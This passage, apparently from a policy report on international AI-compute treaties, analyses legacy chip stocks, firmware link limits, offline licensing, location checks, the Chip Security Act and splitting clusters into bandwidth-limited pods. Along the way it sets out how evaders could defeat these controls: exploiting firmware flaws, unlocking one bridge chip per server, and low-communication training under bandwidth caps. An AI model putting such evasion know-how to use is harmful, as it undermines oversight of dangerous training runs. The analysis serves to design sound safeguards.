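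The argument depends on compliant developers continuing to advance. Aarne and Petrie have in mind a system where developers can keep training larger models if their chips can prove that the work meets agreed conditions. A link cap intended to stop large training runs would instead keep compliant developers' runs below a fixed size. If that limit were 10²⁶ operations, the evader with a legacy cluster of 290,000 H100s would have a tenfold advantage over every compliant developer, and that advantage would not shrink with time.

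Better models may protect against worse ones in some fields. For example, a defender with a stronger model could find and fix software flaws before an attacker found them. It is less clear that a better model would protect a population against a new pathogen, because people would also have to manufacture and distribute vaccines. If a fixed level of capability stays dangerous, better training methods make the legacy stock more threatening every year. If the computation needed for such a capability halved annually, an evader who needed 29,000 H100s at first would need about 3,600 three years later.

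Aarne and Petrie expect large quantities of recent chips without flexHEGs to remain after any requirement begins, and they list stockpiling such chips as a way to attack the system. They want inspectors to check that owners are not assembling these chips into large unregistered clusters. They would also have the parties lower the permitted size of unregistered clusters if oversight worked badly or models trained on them turned out to be more dangerous than expected. Their frontier argument is thus a reason to tolerate small amounts of undeclared computing, but hardly a reason to tolerate clusters of tens of thousands of chips.

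If the treaty lets licensed companies keep improving their models, competition may be enough to deter a commercial firm from breaking the treaty to train a model on old chips. The firm would be risking its business for a product that its licensed competitors could soon beat. Competition may not deter a state that wants one particular military capability, because the state would not need to sell its model or match the best one in the world.

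### How quickly old chips leave service

Dilution doesn't reduce the number of legacy chips; only failure, retirement or some form of conversion can. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at three to six years, but a typical lifespan doesn't show how long the longest-lasting chips will work. A treaty therefore can't assume that the legacy stock will be gone six years after the last uncapped sale. A small surviving fraction could be enough for an evader, who needs only one in every 690 chips from a stock of 20 million H100e to reach 29,000 H100e.

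In a simple model, a constant fraction d of the remaining stock disappears each year, so an initial stock S falls to S × (1 − d)^t after t years. At a loss of 9 per cent a year, 20 million H100e would take about 70 years to fall below 29,000. The table compares that rate with the rates implied by average lives of six and three years, and also includes the larger stock that would result from a three-year design delay.

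| Yearly loss | Average life (years) | Years for 20 million H100e to fall below 29,000 | Years for 310 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 11 | 69 | 98 |
| 15% | 6 | 39 | 56 |
| 28% | 3 | 20 | 28 |

These figures are not forecasts, because chips probably do not fail at a constant rate for decades, and spare parts and software support would become scarce long before the end of the century. Old chips would also be far worse than others an evader might buy or steal. Still, natural losses would have to be very high, or rise steeply with age, to remove the danger within the 3.5 to 7.5 years that a transition to capped chips might take.

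Failure rates in data centres can also overstate how quickly the stock shrinks. A training job may stop because of a cable, a software error or a memory fault that technicians can fix, and only permanent losses reduce the stock. Even permanent losses would do little to hinder an evader during a training run. At 9 per cent a year, a cluster of 29,000 H100s would lose about 740 in 100 days, which the evader could cover with a small reserve.

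Accounting schedules are no better as a guide. A company spreads the cost of its servers over the years it expects to use them, and by the end of that period their value in its accounts is close to zero, though the chips still work. A treaty that treated fully depreciated chips as retired would therefore miss working hardware and give owners a reason to shorten their schedules.

Owners mostly retire chips when something else would make more money with the same space and electricity. At present they have good reason to keep them. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30 per cent that year, and its *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for the output of AI models was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. When xAI expanded its Colossus 2 data centre, it kept the roughly 300,000 H100e at Colossus 1, and Anthropic agreed to rent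 all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone has about ten times the capacity needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

Long contracts also keep chips in use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, most of OpenAI's rental agreements are reportedly long-term, so the chips stay in its fleet for several years while newer ones join them. A link cap might lead owners to keep legacy chips longer than they would without a treaty, since those chips would be able to do things that their replacements could not.

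Electricity shortages, by contrast, encourage companies to replace old chips sooner. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and an A100 at 400, but the A100 has less than a third of the H100's computing capacity. H100s therefore provide about 1.8 times as much computing per watt. Google's TPU v6e provides about 2.8 times as much per watt as the earlier v5e. A company that could not get more electricity for a site would have a strong reason to replace its oldest chips, even if they worked and customers were still willing to rent them.

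That pressure may ease. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, count 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction, including more than 24 gigawatts at an advanced stage and due for delivery in 2027. They suggest that the shortage could move from data centres to chips. SemiAnalysis was forecasting that 43 gigawatts would be completed in 2027, while an investor they cite expected only about 25. If the higher figure is closer, companies will have powered buildings without enough accelerators to fill them, and will want to keep all their old ones.

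When a data centre retires a chip because it lacks the power to run it, the owner can usually sell it to a smaller company or to a buyer in a country with cheaper electricity. A stock that began with a few large cloud companies can therefore become scattered among hundreds of owners. Unless a treaty requires verified destruction, commercial retirement may make legacy chips harder to trace without much reducing their number. A state assembling a hidden cluster would have little reason to mind their inefficiency. A run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would take about 92,000 A100s, and the chips alone would draw about 37 megawatts, compared with 20 megawatts for the same run on H100s.

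## Adding a link limit by firmware update

A firmware update is the quickest way a treaty could try to restrict legacy chips without waiting for owners to replace them. Data-centre owners install such updates routinely, and this one would need no new equipment. If it worked, it would close the loophole for every chip that received it.

Other parties could rely on this kind of retrofit only if it passed four tests:

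1. Enforcement: the chip can hold its links to the limit.
2. Confirmation: outsiders can check that the owner has installed the update.
3. Permanence: the owner cannot remove the limit without anyone noticing.
4. Trust: both sides accept that the code does what the treaty requires and nothing else.

For now, these tests apply only to proposals. The most detailed proposal for existing chips restricts computing itself, so a treaty would have to adapt it to restrict links.

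### Petrie's offline licence

Researchers at CNAS and RAND first proposed offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless its owner keeps supplying it with new digital licences from a regulator. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version that a manufacturer could deliver as firmware to both new chips and those already sold.

A licence in this design is a small file containing the identity of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with a private key. The chip then follows these steps:

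1. At start-up, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature.
2. It looks for a licence that names this chip, has a higher number than any licence it has already used, and carries the regulator's signature.
3. If it finds none, it refuses to compute and requests one.
4. If it finds one, it permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

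The example licence in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) allows 10¹⁵ cycles, enough for about six days of continuous work on an H100. The chip needs no internet connection, because its owner can email the regulator a list of chip identities and load the licences by hand. The regulator stops a chip by issuing no more licences for it. Petrie explains that this is an advantage because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place.

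The design depends on three security features: secure boot, rollback protection and secure non-volatile memory. Rollback protection keeps out older code that lacks the licence check. The secure memory, which keeps its contents without power and resists outside changes, holds the record of used licences. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 NVL, a version of the chip on a plug-in card, lists secure boot and rollback protection. Rollback protection needs a safe place to store a version number, so Petrie infers that the H100 has all three features. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on a short public document about one version of the chip, and that document does not give the amount of secure memory still free.

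How well the scheme works could depend on how much free memory a chip has. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused permanent bits. If each licence used up one bit, 100 bits spread over five years would allow a new licence every 18 days. With only 20 bits, each licence would have to last about 91 days, and an owner who stopped cooperating with the regulator just after receiving one could nearly finish a 100-day training run. Petrie suggests avoiding this limit by having the chip generate a random number with each request. The regulator's reply works only for that number, so the chip does not need to keep a record of old licences. The drawback is that the regulator has to answer a request every time a chip restarts.

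Petrie roughly estimated three months for a proof of concept, six for a more robust version and a year until deployment. The transition to capped chips, by comparison, might take 3.5 to 7.5 years. Manufacturers could also load the firmware on new chips at the factory. That would stop the unrestricted stock from growing, so even an imperfect firmware limit could be worth having early.

### Restricting links instead of computing

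A treaty could use Petrie's licence unchanged and have inspectors renew it only while an owner's chips stayed in separate pods. Petrie and Aarne describe a similar arrangement, in which a chip gets its next licence only if auditors have received evidence that its owner kept to the rules. The chip would not need to control its links, but the limit would be only as reliable as the inspectors' evidence about cabling.

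In a more direct version, each chip's licence would list the other chips it may form fast links with and set a maximum rate for all other traffic. The firmware would close or slow any link that broke those terms. A chip whose licence expired could fall back to slow outside links instead of stopping. A hospital running a model on one pod could then keep using it during a dispute with the regulator. This might make owners more willing to accept the update.

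Several components handle the traffic, and each has a drawback as a place for the limit:

| Component | Traffic it controls | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Everything that enters or leaves the chip | Only the manufacturer can sign its firmware |
| Switch inside a server or rack | Fast links between neighbouring accelerators | Traffic can leave through network adapters instead |
| Network adapter | Traffic between servers | The owner can fit a different adapter |
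| Data-centre switch | Traffic between racks | The owner can replace it or cable around it |

The accelerator is the best of these places because an owner cannot replace it with another component and still have an AI chip. In a standard eight-chip H100 server, traffic for other servers leaves each chip through PCIe, the general-purpose connection inside most servers, and then passes through a network adapter. Firmware that limited PCIe traffic to one gigabyte per second would turn the server into a pod of eight, which could perform less than 1/3,000 of a 10²⁶-operation run in 100 days. Filling a chip's 80 gigabytes of memory would take 80 seconds under this limit. That is tolerable for loading a model, but the limit would slow other kinds of work.

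PCIe devices can already run at reduced speeds, so this limit looks feasible, though only Nvidia could determine whether its firmware can enforce the limit if the owner controls the rest of the server. The update would also have to prevent owners from extending NVLink beyond the server, which Nvidia designed the H100 to allow. Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks would be harder to limit because each accelerator has a second fast connection, to the server's main processor, and data could still leave through it if the update slowed only PCIe.

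A finer limit, which let only some chips in different servers communicate quickly, would require each chip to identify the source of its traffic. The encryption that O'Gara and colleagues suggest would do this, but the H100 probably lacks the circuits for it on its NVLink ports. Nvidia advertises protection for NVLink traffic on Blackwell, and for the whole rack on its successor, Rubin. Newer legacy chips may therefore be easier to restrict than H100s, if Nvidia can adapt this data-protection feature to control which chips customers connect.

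Drafters can't assume the same of other manufacturers' chips. Petrie found that public documentation on AI-chip security is generally quite limited, so Google and Huawei would have to disclose how their TPUs and Ascend chips protect firmware and links before anyone could judge whether a retrofit would work. Google joins large groups of TPUs through optical switches that software can rearrange, so it could divide a big cluster without changing the chips, but it could rejoin the cluster just as easily.

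For chips that lack encryption circuits, occasional authentication challenges are a weaker substitute. One chip sends another a random number, the other signs it with its private key, and the first checks the signature against its list of permitted partners. If the answer is wrong or missing, the first chip closes the link. The exchange uses little data, so ordinary firmware could handle it. But a correct answer proves only that a permitted chip was reachable at that moment, not that the data before and after came from that chip. With one challenge a minute, an H100's NVLink ports could send about 27 terabytes between checks, equal to 135 full sets of changes for the 100-billion-parameter model considered earlier. Challenges would stop careless or casual violations, but not an evader who planned for them.

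### Confirming the installation

The H100 can supply evidence for the confirmation test through attestation, in which the chip produces a signed report. An inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's list of public keys. If the inspector also supplies a random number for the chip to include in the report, the owner cannot submit an old one.

The attestation report should cover more than the current firmware version. A chip running the restricted code may still accept the previous version after a restart if its owner has not raised the stored number that blocks older code. Petrie therefore wants attestation to include that number, and the manufacturer would have to add it if existing reports omit it. Reports should also show how many licences a chip has used, since an owner could otherwise save unused ones for when the regulator stops issuing more.

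Older chips may not be able to provide this evidence. The H100 was Nvidia's first chip with confidential computing, which lets customers check a chip's state remotely. The roughly one million A100s and A800s might need physical inspection or a different rule instead.

Attestation also covers only the chips that an owner declares. A company could submit valid reports for 100,000 declared chips while running 29,000 undeclared ones on the old firmware. The reports would still be useful, because a declared chip that stopped sending them would attract attention within days.

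### Keeping the limit in place

Rollback protection blocks older firmware, but a chip will still run any manufacturer-signed version at or above its stored version number. Petrie warns that if one signed release has a flaw, an owner can decline later updates and exploit the flaw indefinitely. The regulator would have to find such flaws early and refuse licences to chips without the corrected version.

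The attacks that Petrie considers differ most in how cheaply an evader could repeat them:

| Type of attack | Cost | Scalability | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered or outdated firmware | Low, once a flaw is known | Thousands of chips | Secure boot and rollback protection |
| Reused or copied licences | Low | Thousands of chips | Recorded licence numbers and unique chip identities |
| Stolen signing key or an insider's help | High, but paid once | Potentially every chip | Secure key storage and, for licences, several regulators' signatures |
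| Physical tampering | High for each chip | Difficult to repeat reliably | Unannounced inspections |

Petrie considers cheap, repeatable attacks the most important to prevent. Physical tampering may defeat a firmware limit, but it might require expensive equipment and be hard to do reliably on thousands of chips. If each chip took one technician a full day, an evader with 29,000 H100s would need 116 technicians for a year. Inspectors could notice the staff, the equipment, the damaged chips and the servers out of service. This is a strong answer to the tampering objection where inspectors can arrive unannounced.

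A link limit added by firmware update is weaker against a well-funded organisation that can operate in secret. Petrie's 2025 paper treats a secret $1 billion project with considerable hardware expertise as the main opponent, and accepts that firmware mechanisms could be vulnerable to sophisticated attacks on a single point of failure. For 29,000 chips, $1 billion is about $34,000 per chip, more than most estimates of an H100's price. The paper proposes putting thousands of independent security circuits in each chip, so that an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging anything else. Even 10,000 circuits would occupy less than 1 per cent of an H100-sized chip, but manufacturers can add them only to new designs.

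A link limit would also take less tampering to evade than Petrie's licence. If unlicensed chips stop computing, an evader must unlock every chip it wants to use. If the firmware restricts only outside links, one unlocked chip in each eight-chip server could act as a bridge for the other seven, so the evader would need to tamper with about 3,600 of its 29,000 H100s. With Blackwell racks, it would need to unlock only about 160 chips, one per rack. Each unlocked chip would be a bottleneck, so an evader might need several per pod, but the total would still be far below the size of the cluster. Drafters who fear physical tampering therefore have a reason to combine the link limit with a licence to compute.

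### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has restricted how buyers could use its chips before. In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up gaming cards, it announced that its new GeForce RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at about half speed and that it would sell a separate product for miners. To enforce the limit, Nvidia relied on checks between the chip, its firmware and its driver (the software through which a computer operates the card).

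The limit began to fail almost at once. In March, Nvidia mistakenly released a developer driver that removed it from some cards. Miners' software recovered part of the lost speed on other models later in 2021, and by May 2022 software from the mining company NiceHash ran most of the limited cards at full speed. Nvidia dropped the limit later that year, after Ethereum stopped using mining.

A link limit would have some advantages over the mining limiter. It would not need to recognise a particular kind of work, as the mining limiter did, and Petrie expects offline licensing to be simpler for the same reason. Miners also faced no inspectors and broke no treaty. But they defeated the limit with software that any owner could download, even though they had only a modest amount of money at stake per card. Nvidia's own mistake is just as relevant, because one wrong release undid the restriction.

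Nvidia also did not try to retrofit cards that customers had already bought. When it extended the limiter to other models in May 2021, it restricted only newly manufactured cards. Owners of AI chips have paid far more for their hardware and would have more reason to object to a retrofit.

### Who signs the code and who installs it

Only the manufacturer can sign firmware that an existing chip will accept. This stops most owners from removing the limit, but the manufacturer, and any government that can compel it, could still do so. Petrie suggests that licences could require signatures from several regulators, such as two-thirds of an approved group. No regulator could then issue a licence alone, but the manufacturer could still replace the firmware that checks the signatures. The parties might put the manufacturer's signing key under joint control, though they could never be certain that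 no copy remained.

Google and Amazon design accelerators mainly for their own data centres, so the company that owns the chips often also signs their firmware. By early 2026 they had acquired about 8 million of these chips. A regulator could supervise their signing process but could not rely on the separation between manufacturer and owner that exists when Meta or Microsoft buys from Nvidia.

Trust in such an update is hardest to establish between rival states. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches. An update that let a foreign regulator slow every Nvidia chip in China would give Chinese officials much more reason for suspicion.

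Auditors could reduce this suspicion but not remove it. Nvidia could show its source code to experts from several countries, who would compile it themselves and compare the result with the version that chips report. This would show that the chips run the code the experts have read, but the circuits could still contain hidden functions. Petrie and Aarne also expect firmware on a proprietary chip to be harder to verify than code on a purpose-built processor. Because manufacturers have an interest in keeping costs and disruption low, Petrie also recommends testing by outside researchers and rewards for anyone who reports a flaw.

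Even a trusted update has no effect until owners install it, and legacy chips will keep working on their old firmware. Where governments cannot order owners to update, Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future chip purchases. Large cloud companies would probably comply, since they need to keep buying new chips. These conditions would give buyers of smuggled chips no reason to update, because they have no warranty or export approval to lose.

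A manufacturer outside the treaty creates a larger gap. If China did not join, Huawei could refuse to sign an update for its million or more Ascend chips, and nobody else could sign one. Petrie and Aarne point out that different companies make the components around an accelerator, so treaty members might get help from the supplier of a network adapter if the chip designer refused. But a determined owner could replace that adapter.

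### Location software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that can report where some of its chips are. It announced the tool in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor chips across their data centres. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the company would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Nvidia later announced, on 30 November 2026, that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, to help combat smuggling and diversion. The tool covers more than 100,000 of Nvidia's data-centre chips, roughly 1 per cent of those the company had sold by October 2025.

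EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses server data and communication delays. Delay limits how far away a chip can be, because no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a trusted server sends a chip a challenge and receives a signed answer within 0.8 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 80 kilometres. An owner can delay the answer to make a chip look farther away, but cannot make it look closer. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, published by an advocacy group that supports such checks, gives the precision as about 50 miles (80 kilometres). It adds that prototypes already run on H100s and that the method needs only a software update.

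Location checks pass part of the confirmation test, because they can show that a declared chip is still in roughly the right place. They do not help with enforcement, because a check accurate to 50 miles cannot distinguish two separate pods in one building from a single large cluster.

The US Congress is close to requiring such checks for exports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that implementing the bill would cost $12 million up to 2031, which is little compared with the price of the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored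 the bill, said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could meet the requirements.

Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the bill on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text.

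An earlier version, offered in June as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), would give the Commerce Department one year to require a way of checking whether exported chips had been diverted. The methods could include site audits, statements from trusted US companies, or location signals. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the original bill allowed only 180 days, and that "periodic" audits would give owners time to move chips before the auditors arrived. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection to periodic audits would apply equally to inspections for tampered chips.

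Huizenga's text would not provide the legal basis for a link limit. It does not direct the department to require any mechanism that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, and slowing a chip's links would do that. It excludes network switch chips and all chips inside the United States, which has most of the world's capacity. The requirement also applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country, so a chip that stays with its foreign owner might not be covered. The department could still verify the location of chips already abroad.

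Supporters cite these exclusions when they argue for the Act. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund assures critics that location software could not alter a chip's performance or disable it. A government that wanted a link limit would need a separate law, which would require owners to accept the kind of control that the Act's advocates have promised to avoid.

### The limit against a firm and against a state

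A firmware limit could be credible against a commercial firm that buys its chips from Nvidia. The firm cannot sign its own firmware, and it depends on Nvidia for repairs and future chips. Unlocking thousands of chips would involve many employees, any of whom could report it, and would take place in buildings that inspectors might enter. The limit would succeed if every declared chip attested that it was running the restricted firmware, unannounced inspections found no tampering, and Nvidia could correct a flaw before many owners exploited it. The main weakness is that a firm could exploit a software flaw, like those that defeated the mining limiter, without opening a server. Google and Amazon would need outside supervision of the teams that sign firmware for their chips.

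A state that buys foreign chips has more ways to evade the limit. It can keep some chips undeclared and never update them, or pay for physical tampering at a secret site. The limit could still delay such a state and give warning. If the chips also needed a new licence every week or two, a government that expelled inspectors would have to unlock its declared chips quickly or lose the use of them. Petrie and Aarne point out that evidence of tampering can deter an owner who wants to cheat secretly, but that against one prepared to cheat openly, a chip must disable itself before the attacker gets past its protection. A firmware update cannot add the physical sensors this requires.

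A firmware limit would not be credible by itself against a state that controls a major chip manufacturer. The United States could order Nvidia to sign firmware without the limit, and China could order Huawei to do the same. Either state could then remove the limit from its domestic stock about as fast as owners could install an update. Other parties would need a restriction that the manufacturer could not remove by signing new firmware, and that would take long enough to remove that they could respond.

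## Restricting links with added equipment and rewiring

A treaty can also slow the links between legacy chips without changing the chips. The owner removes the fast connections between groups of chips or replaces them with slow ones, and inspectors check that the fast connections are not restored. New firmware cannot replace a missing cable, so the limit does not depend on the chip's manufacturer or on any government that controls the manufacturer. It also works for any make of chip. Its main weakness is that anyone who controls the building can put the cables back.

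### Dividing a cluster into pods

Scher and Thiergart describe this method in detail. Their procedure has five parts:

1. The owner divides its accelerators into pods of about 128 and keeps the fast links inside each pod.
2. All traffic between a pod and the outside passes through equipment with a physical switch. One setting allows about 1 megabit per second, or 125 kilobytes per second (KB/s). The other allows a normal data-centre speed, such as 400 gigabits per second.
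3. Inspectors make random visits to check the cables and switches, and cameras watch them between visits.
4. Inspectors also monitor the supply of slow cables and equipment, so that an owner cannot fit faster versions that look the same.
5. The owner uses the fast setting only at scheduled times, for example to load a model.

Inspectors would not need to see the owner's code, training data or models. Scher and Thiergart rate the method's feasibility as high and expect development to take less than two years. Technicians could start earlier by unplugging cables, though that may not be a good long-term solution.

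A pod of 128 H100s working alone would take about 62 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. To finish in 100 days, an evader would have to connect about 227 pods, which is enough for random inspection to be effective. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s in 781 pods, and its owner has secretly rewired 227 of them. If p is the share of altered pods and every check of an altered pod exposes it, n random checks find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Here p is 29 per cent, so nine checks give a 95 per cent chance of detection. If the owner spread the 227 pods over ten data centres of this size, inspectors would need about 100 checks across all ten for the same chance.

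These odds apply only to declared pods, and only to changes that are still in place when inspectors arrive. An owner could reconnect the pods after a visit and separate them before the next one, so the procedure also needs cameras.

### Calculating the speed limit

Scher and Thiergart base their limit of 125 KB/s on Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on about 16,000 H100s. In ordinary training, the pods exchange a full set of parameter changes at every step, which is about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A step took 6.2 seconds, so each pod needed about 131 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in each direction.

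A pod that answers questions needs far less bandwidth. Meta reported that 16 H100s could process about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of input per second. At the same rate per chip, 128 chips could process 40,000. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any of them. Incoming text needs 40,000 × 17 / 8 = 85,000 bytes per second (85 KB/s). Outgoing text needs only about 17 KB/s, because models generate text more slowly than they process it. On these figures, training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as answering questions.

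Low-communication training makes the gap much smaller. In one such method, DiLoCo, each pod trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the pods average their accumulated changes. Scher and Thiergart assume that pods could exchange changes 100 times less often and also compress them 100-fold. Each pod would then send 8.1 gigabytes every 620 seconds, or about 13 megabytes per second (MB/s). They want to make even such training about 100 times slower, so they propose a limit of 125 KB/s, which is still above the 85 KB/s needed for text.

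An evader could instead split the model itself, putting successive layers in different pods. The pods would exchange intermediate results for each token, which take much less bandwidth than parameter changes. Scher and Thiergart consider a model whose layers pass on 5,000 numbers per token, at 16 bits each. A 125 KB/s link could carry the results for 12.5 tokens per second. Even if compression raised that rate 100-fold, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's.

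The limit would also make loading a model very slow. Copying Llama 3.1 405B into a pod at 125 KB/s would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest scheduled periods of high bandwidth, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits per second, the model would load in about 16 seconds.

But a pod could also send out a full set of parameter changes in those 16 seconds, so an evader could use the schedule to synchronise its pods 50 times in 100 days. Drafters could prevent this by allowing fast traffic only into the pod, through a one-way link known as a data diode. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes such links for new data centres that protect AI models from theft, and concludes that developers could build these sites today with proven technology. Data diodes are available, but fitting them to existing pods would be a separate engineering job.

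### Updating the 2024 assumptions

The assumed 10,000-fold saving in communication dates from 2024 and extrapolates from small experiments. DiLoCo had matched ordinary training with 500 times fewer exchanges, but on a model of only 150 million parameters. In a later test with 1.1 billion parameters, it did slightly worse than ordinary training with 125 times fewer exchanges, and worse still with 500 times fewer. The compression figure came from fine-tuning, which adapts an already trained model. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that multiplying the two savings is imprecise.

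Later results are larger in scale but do not reach a 10,000-fold reduction in communication. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that researchers have used DiLoCo and its variants to train models of up to 10 billion parameters with up to 500 times less communication. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) combines infrequent exchanges with compression and reduces communication by up to 3,000 times. The table applies these savings to the Llama example.

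| Reduction in communication | Basis | Speed each pod needs | Slowdown at 125 KB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 131 GB/s | 1,000,000-fold |
| 500-fold | Models of up to 10 billion parameters | 262 MB/s | 2,100-fold |
| 3,000-fold | Combined method of 2025 | 44 MB/s | 350-fold |
| 10,000-fold | Scher and Thiergart's assumption | 13 MB/s | 105-fold |
| 58,500-fold | Best separate results before 2025, multiplied | 2.2 MB/s | 18-fold |

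The proposed limit therefore still has some margin over these results. That margin could disappear if DiLoCo's 500-fold saving were combined with the 117-fold compression reported for fine-tuning, as in the last row, but nobody has shown that both would work together on a large model.

A limit of 1 GB/s, which Ansari traces to the Bureau of Industry and Security, may already be too loose to work. It is 8,000 times higher than Scher and Thiergart's limit, and every low-communication method in the table could run at full speed under it. If those methods work for frontier models, neither a fixed set nor a firmware limit at 1 GB/s would stop a forbidden run.

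Even at 125 KB/s, an evader could avoid the slowdown by letting each pod keep training while it sends its changes. Sending 8.1 gigabytes would take 18 hours, so the pods could synchronise about 133 times in 100 days without pausing training. But the copies of the model might drift too far apart for averaging to work. Each pod would take more than 10,000 steps between exchanges, compared with 500 in the DiLoCo experiments. There would also be 227 copies, whereas *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* describes results with up to eight copies that match those of ordinary training. Today's methods would probably fail, but no published experiment settles the question for a frontier model.

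Researchers are still developing training methods that need less bandwidth. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) and *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) both describe such methods. A treaty would therefore need a way to lower the bandwidth limit without a new round of negotiations.

There is less room to lower the limit than in 2024, because chips now produce text faster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) assumes 2,000 tokens per second per chip for a large cluster at full capacity. At that rate, a pod of 128 chips would produce 256,000 tokens per second and need 544 KB/s, more than four times the proposed limit. The format companies usually use to stream answers to customers adds about 200 bytes per token, which would raise the pod's output to about 51 MB/s, more than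 Scher and Thiergart's figure for low-communication training.

Owners could solve this by adding the formatting outside the pod and compressing the text inside it. Scher and Thiergart think compression could reduce a token to less than one bit, which would bring the pod's output below 32 KB/s. A limit of 125 KB/s is therefore still possible for text, but only if owners change their software. Images, audio and video need more bandwidth, so some pods might have to handle text only.

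A limit on link speed cannot stop work that needs little communication. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers might come to spend most of their computation on generating text for models to learn from. Separate pods could do that and send out the results as ordinary text. If this work made up 90 per cent of a run, an evader who needed 29,000 H100s would need fast links between only 2,900 of them, or 23 pods.

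### Adding hardware to servers

An owner can reconnect a cable in minutes, so drafters may want equipment that is harder to remove. Petrie and Aarne designed the flexHEG mainly for new chips, but they also consider ways to add its parts to existing servers. Three of these retrofits could help enforce a link cap.

**A replacement network adapter** could restrict traffic between servers. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the adapter must get approval from an outside body to communicate with a list of other devices, and the approval can limit speed or time. The adapter then encrypts its traffic so that only the approved devices can read it. This would be close to a fixed set. The adapter would not control traffic over NVLink, but this would not matter if those links stayed inside a single pod.

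Companies other than the chip designer can make such adapters, and Amazon is already fitting its own in Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Modern adapters have encryption circuits and programmable processors and can carry up to 800 gigabits per second, but they lack a design that rival states could all inspect and trust. Petrie and Aarne estimate that assessing the existing adapters would take two to four person-years, and that designing an open security processor would take 10 to 40. Large cloud companies would also have to replace their own systems for encryption and network management, which Petrie and Aarne consider possible but costly. An owner could defeat the limit by replacing the adapter with an ordinary one.

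**A plug-in monitoring processor** would sit in a spare server slot and read the accelerator's memory. It would not restrict links, but it could provide evidence that a pod was taking part in a forbidden training run. Third parties could make it, and it may fit in existing racks, since each tray in a 72-chip rack has eight storage drive slots that owners may not all use. A prototype already measures power use, but reading memory is harder because Nvidia's confidential computing blocks outside devices from doing so. The owner could unplug the processor or feed it false readings, since the accelerator's network traffic does not pass through it. It is therefore the least useful of the three options for a link cap.

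A tamper-evident enclosure would show whether anyone had opened the server to replace the adapter. It could consist of special seals, locks and cameras, some borrowed from nuclear monitoring. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting these tools would take 2 to 10 person-years and give usable results within one to three years. Specialist companies could do the work, such as TamperSec, which is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a LessWrong post, jonathan h advertised jobs there for engineers to design prototypes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still lists tamper-proof server enclosures as an open research task.

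An evader would try to open the enclosure without leaving a mark. People have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be difficult to do this across much of a data centre without detection. They also describe a stronger enclosure that destroys the chip by discharging capacitors through it when sensors detect a break-in. Manufacturers could add this enclosure to existing chips. However, they expect that states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they cannot estimate the cost per device.

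Petrie and Aarne suggest spending $10 million to $100 million on a programme to develop the whole system. They think deployment could follow in two to four years if the parts fit easily into existing servers. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait for chip designers to build the system into new products, which would not help with legacy chips. A link cap might need less time and money, because much of the programme is for software that checks which calculations the chips perform.

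In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues expect early versions to combine a custom adapter with simple locks, seals, sensors and cameras. These versions would depend on inspectors almost as much as rewiring does.

### Blocking other routes out of a pod

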